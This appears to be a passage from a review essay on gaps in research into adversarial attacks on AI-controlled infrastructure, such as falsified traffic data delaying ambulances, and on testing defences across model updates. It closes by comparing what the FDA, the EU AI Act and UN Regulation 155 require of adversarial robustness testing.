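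We found no published test that measured whether false traffic data delays ambulances. In *Simulating Malicious Attacks on VANETs for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Cybersecurity* (2022), a simulated driver replayed an emergency vehicle's messages so that other cars gave way. Three of those cars arrived late, but the real emergency vehicle still arrived first. *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks* (2020) simulated false reports of accidents across a city. It did not continually recalculate drivers' routes as jams formed, because even one update a minute would have required over 100 million calculations for a day's traffic.

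*Predicting Cascade Failures in Interdependent Urban Infrastructure Networks* (2025) models how a failure in one city network spreads to another, but does not include an attacker who falsifies data. This gap exists partly because of how researchers divide the subject. In their survey of cyber-physical systems, Wang and colleagues observe that researchers often study attacks on sensors separately from attacks on networks, although one can lead to the other.

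A rough calculation shows why the experiment is worth doing. In Saleh's simulation, ten false vehicles per lane added 11.6 seconds to the average wait on the other roads. An ambulance that waited like any other vehicle at five such junctions would lose 58 seconds. It might lose almost nothing if it had priority at the signals, but it could lose several minutes if queues blocked the road ahead, as in the I-SIG simulation.

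A city could replay past ambulance journeys in a traffic simulator, with and without false traffic reports and with and without signal priority. The study should report the share of calls that miss the response-time target, because an average could hide a few very late arrivals. Researchers could then test whether dispatchers notice the problem when they choose routes from the falsified traffic map in a training room. The main difficulty would be getting the data, since different organisations usually hold the signal and ambulance records, and the ambulance records contain private information.

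### Model updates and failed attacks

We found no published test that followed one defence through months of updates to the model it protects. Most researchers test a fixed version, and their funding or access may end before the next version is released. The test is simple. After every update, the team would rerun a fixed set of old attacks and give an attacker the same number of hours each time to design a new one. The old attacks would show whether the update had reopened a known weakness. New attacks are needed because a model can learn to resist a familiar set without getting better at resisting others.

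Researchers publish some negative results, such as the failure of most altered road signs against production cars. Others appear only as comparisons in papers about successful attacks. For example, Saleh and colleagues tried an existing method that attacks only at critical moments. It altered only about 4% of the traffic signal's decisions, and the average wait was 5.2 seconds, compared with 5.3 without an attack. They caution that they did not retune the method for this junction, which may explain why it failed.

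Nobody knows how many failed attacks remain unpublished. A public register of planned experiments, like those for clinical trials, would give a rough estimate. Journals could also agree to publish studies based on their design, before anyone knows the results.

### What regulators could require

*Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) calls for mandatory adversarial testing of medical AI. Three existing sets of rules already partly address this.

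| Rule | Status | What it asks about adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on AI-enabled device software | Draft issued in January 2025; FDA guidance is not binding | Recommends that manufacturers address threats such as data poisoning and model evasion |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Adopted in 2024, but duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Requires measures against poisoning and adversarial examples "where appropriate" |
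| UN Regulation 155 on vehicle cybersecurity | In force since 2021; applies to all new cars in the EU since July 2024 | Requires risk assessment and security testing, without naming adversarial examples |

The FDA also lets manufacturers get planned model updates authorised in advance, along with a procedure for testing each one. If that procedure included a fixed set of attacks, it would produce the missing record of how a defence performs over time. US law requires makers of internet-connected medical devices to plan for security vulnerabilities, but does not require a specific adversarial test.

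Article 15 is the most explicit of the three and requires robustness throughout a system's life. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the duties were postponed, with the change taking effect in July 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the second group includes many medical devices.

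The listed uses include safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water and electricity. But the Act's introductory text excludes components that serve only cybersecurity, so a waterworks' intrusion detector may fall outside the duty. Cars are mostly outside it too, because the Act leaves them to separate vehicle laws.

For cars, Regulation 155 is therefore more important. It requires "appropriate and sufficient testing" of security measures before approval, and it lists manipulation of the information a sensor collects as a threat. An approval authority could reasonably decide that this covers false LiDAR echoes or altered signs, but this is not explicit in the text. The United States does not apply the regulation.

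None of these rules requires manufacturers to publish full test results. The AI Act comes closest by requiring the instructions for a high-risk system to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested. A hospital or road authority might therefore receive evidence that independent researchers cannot see.
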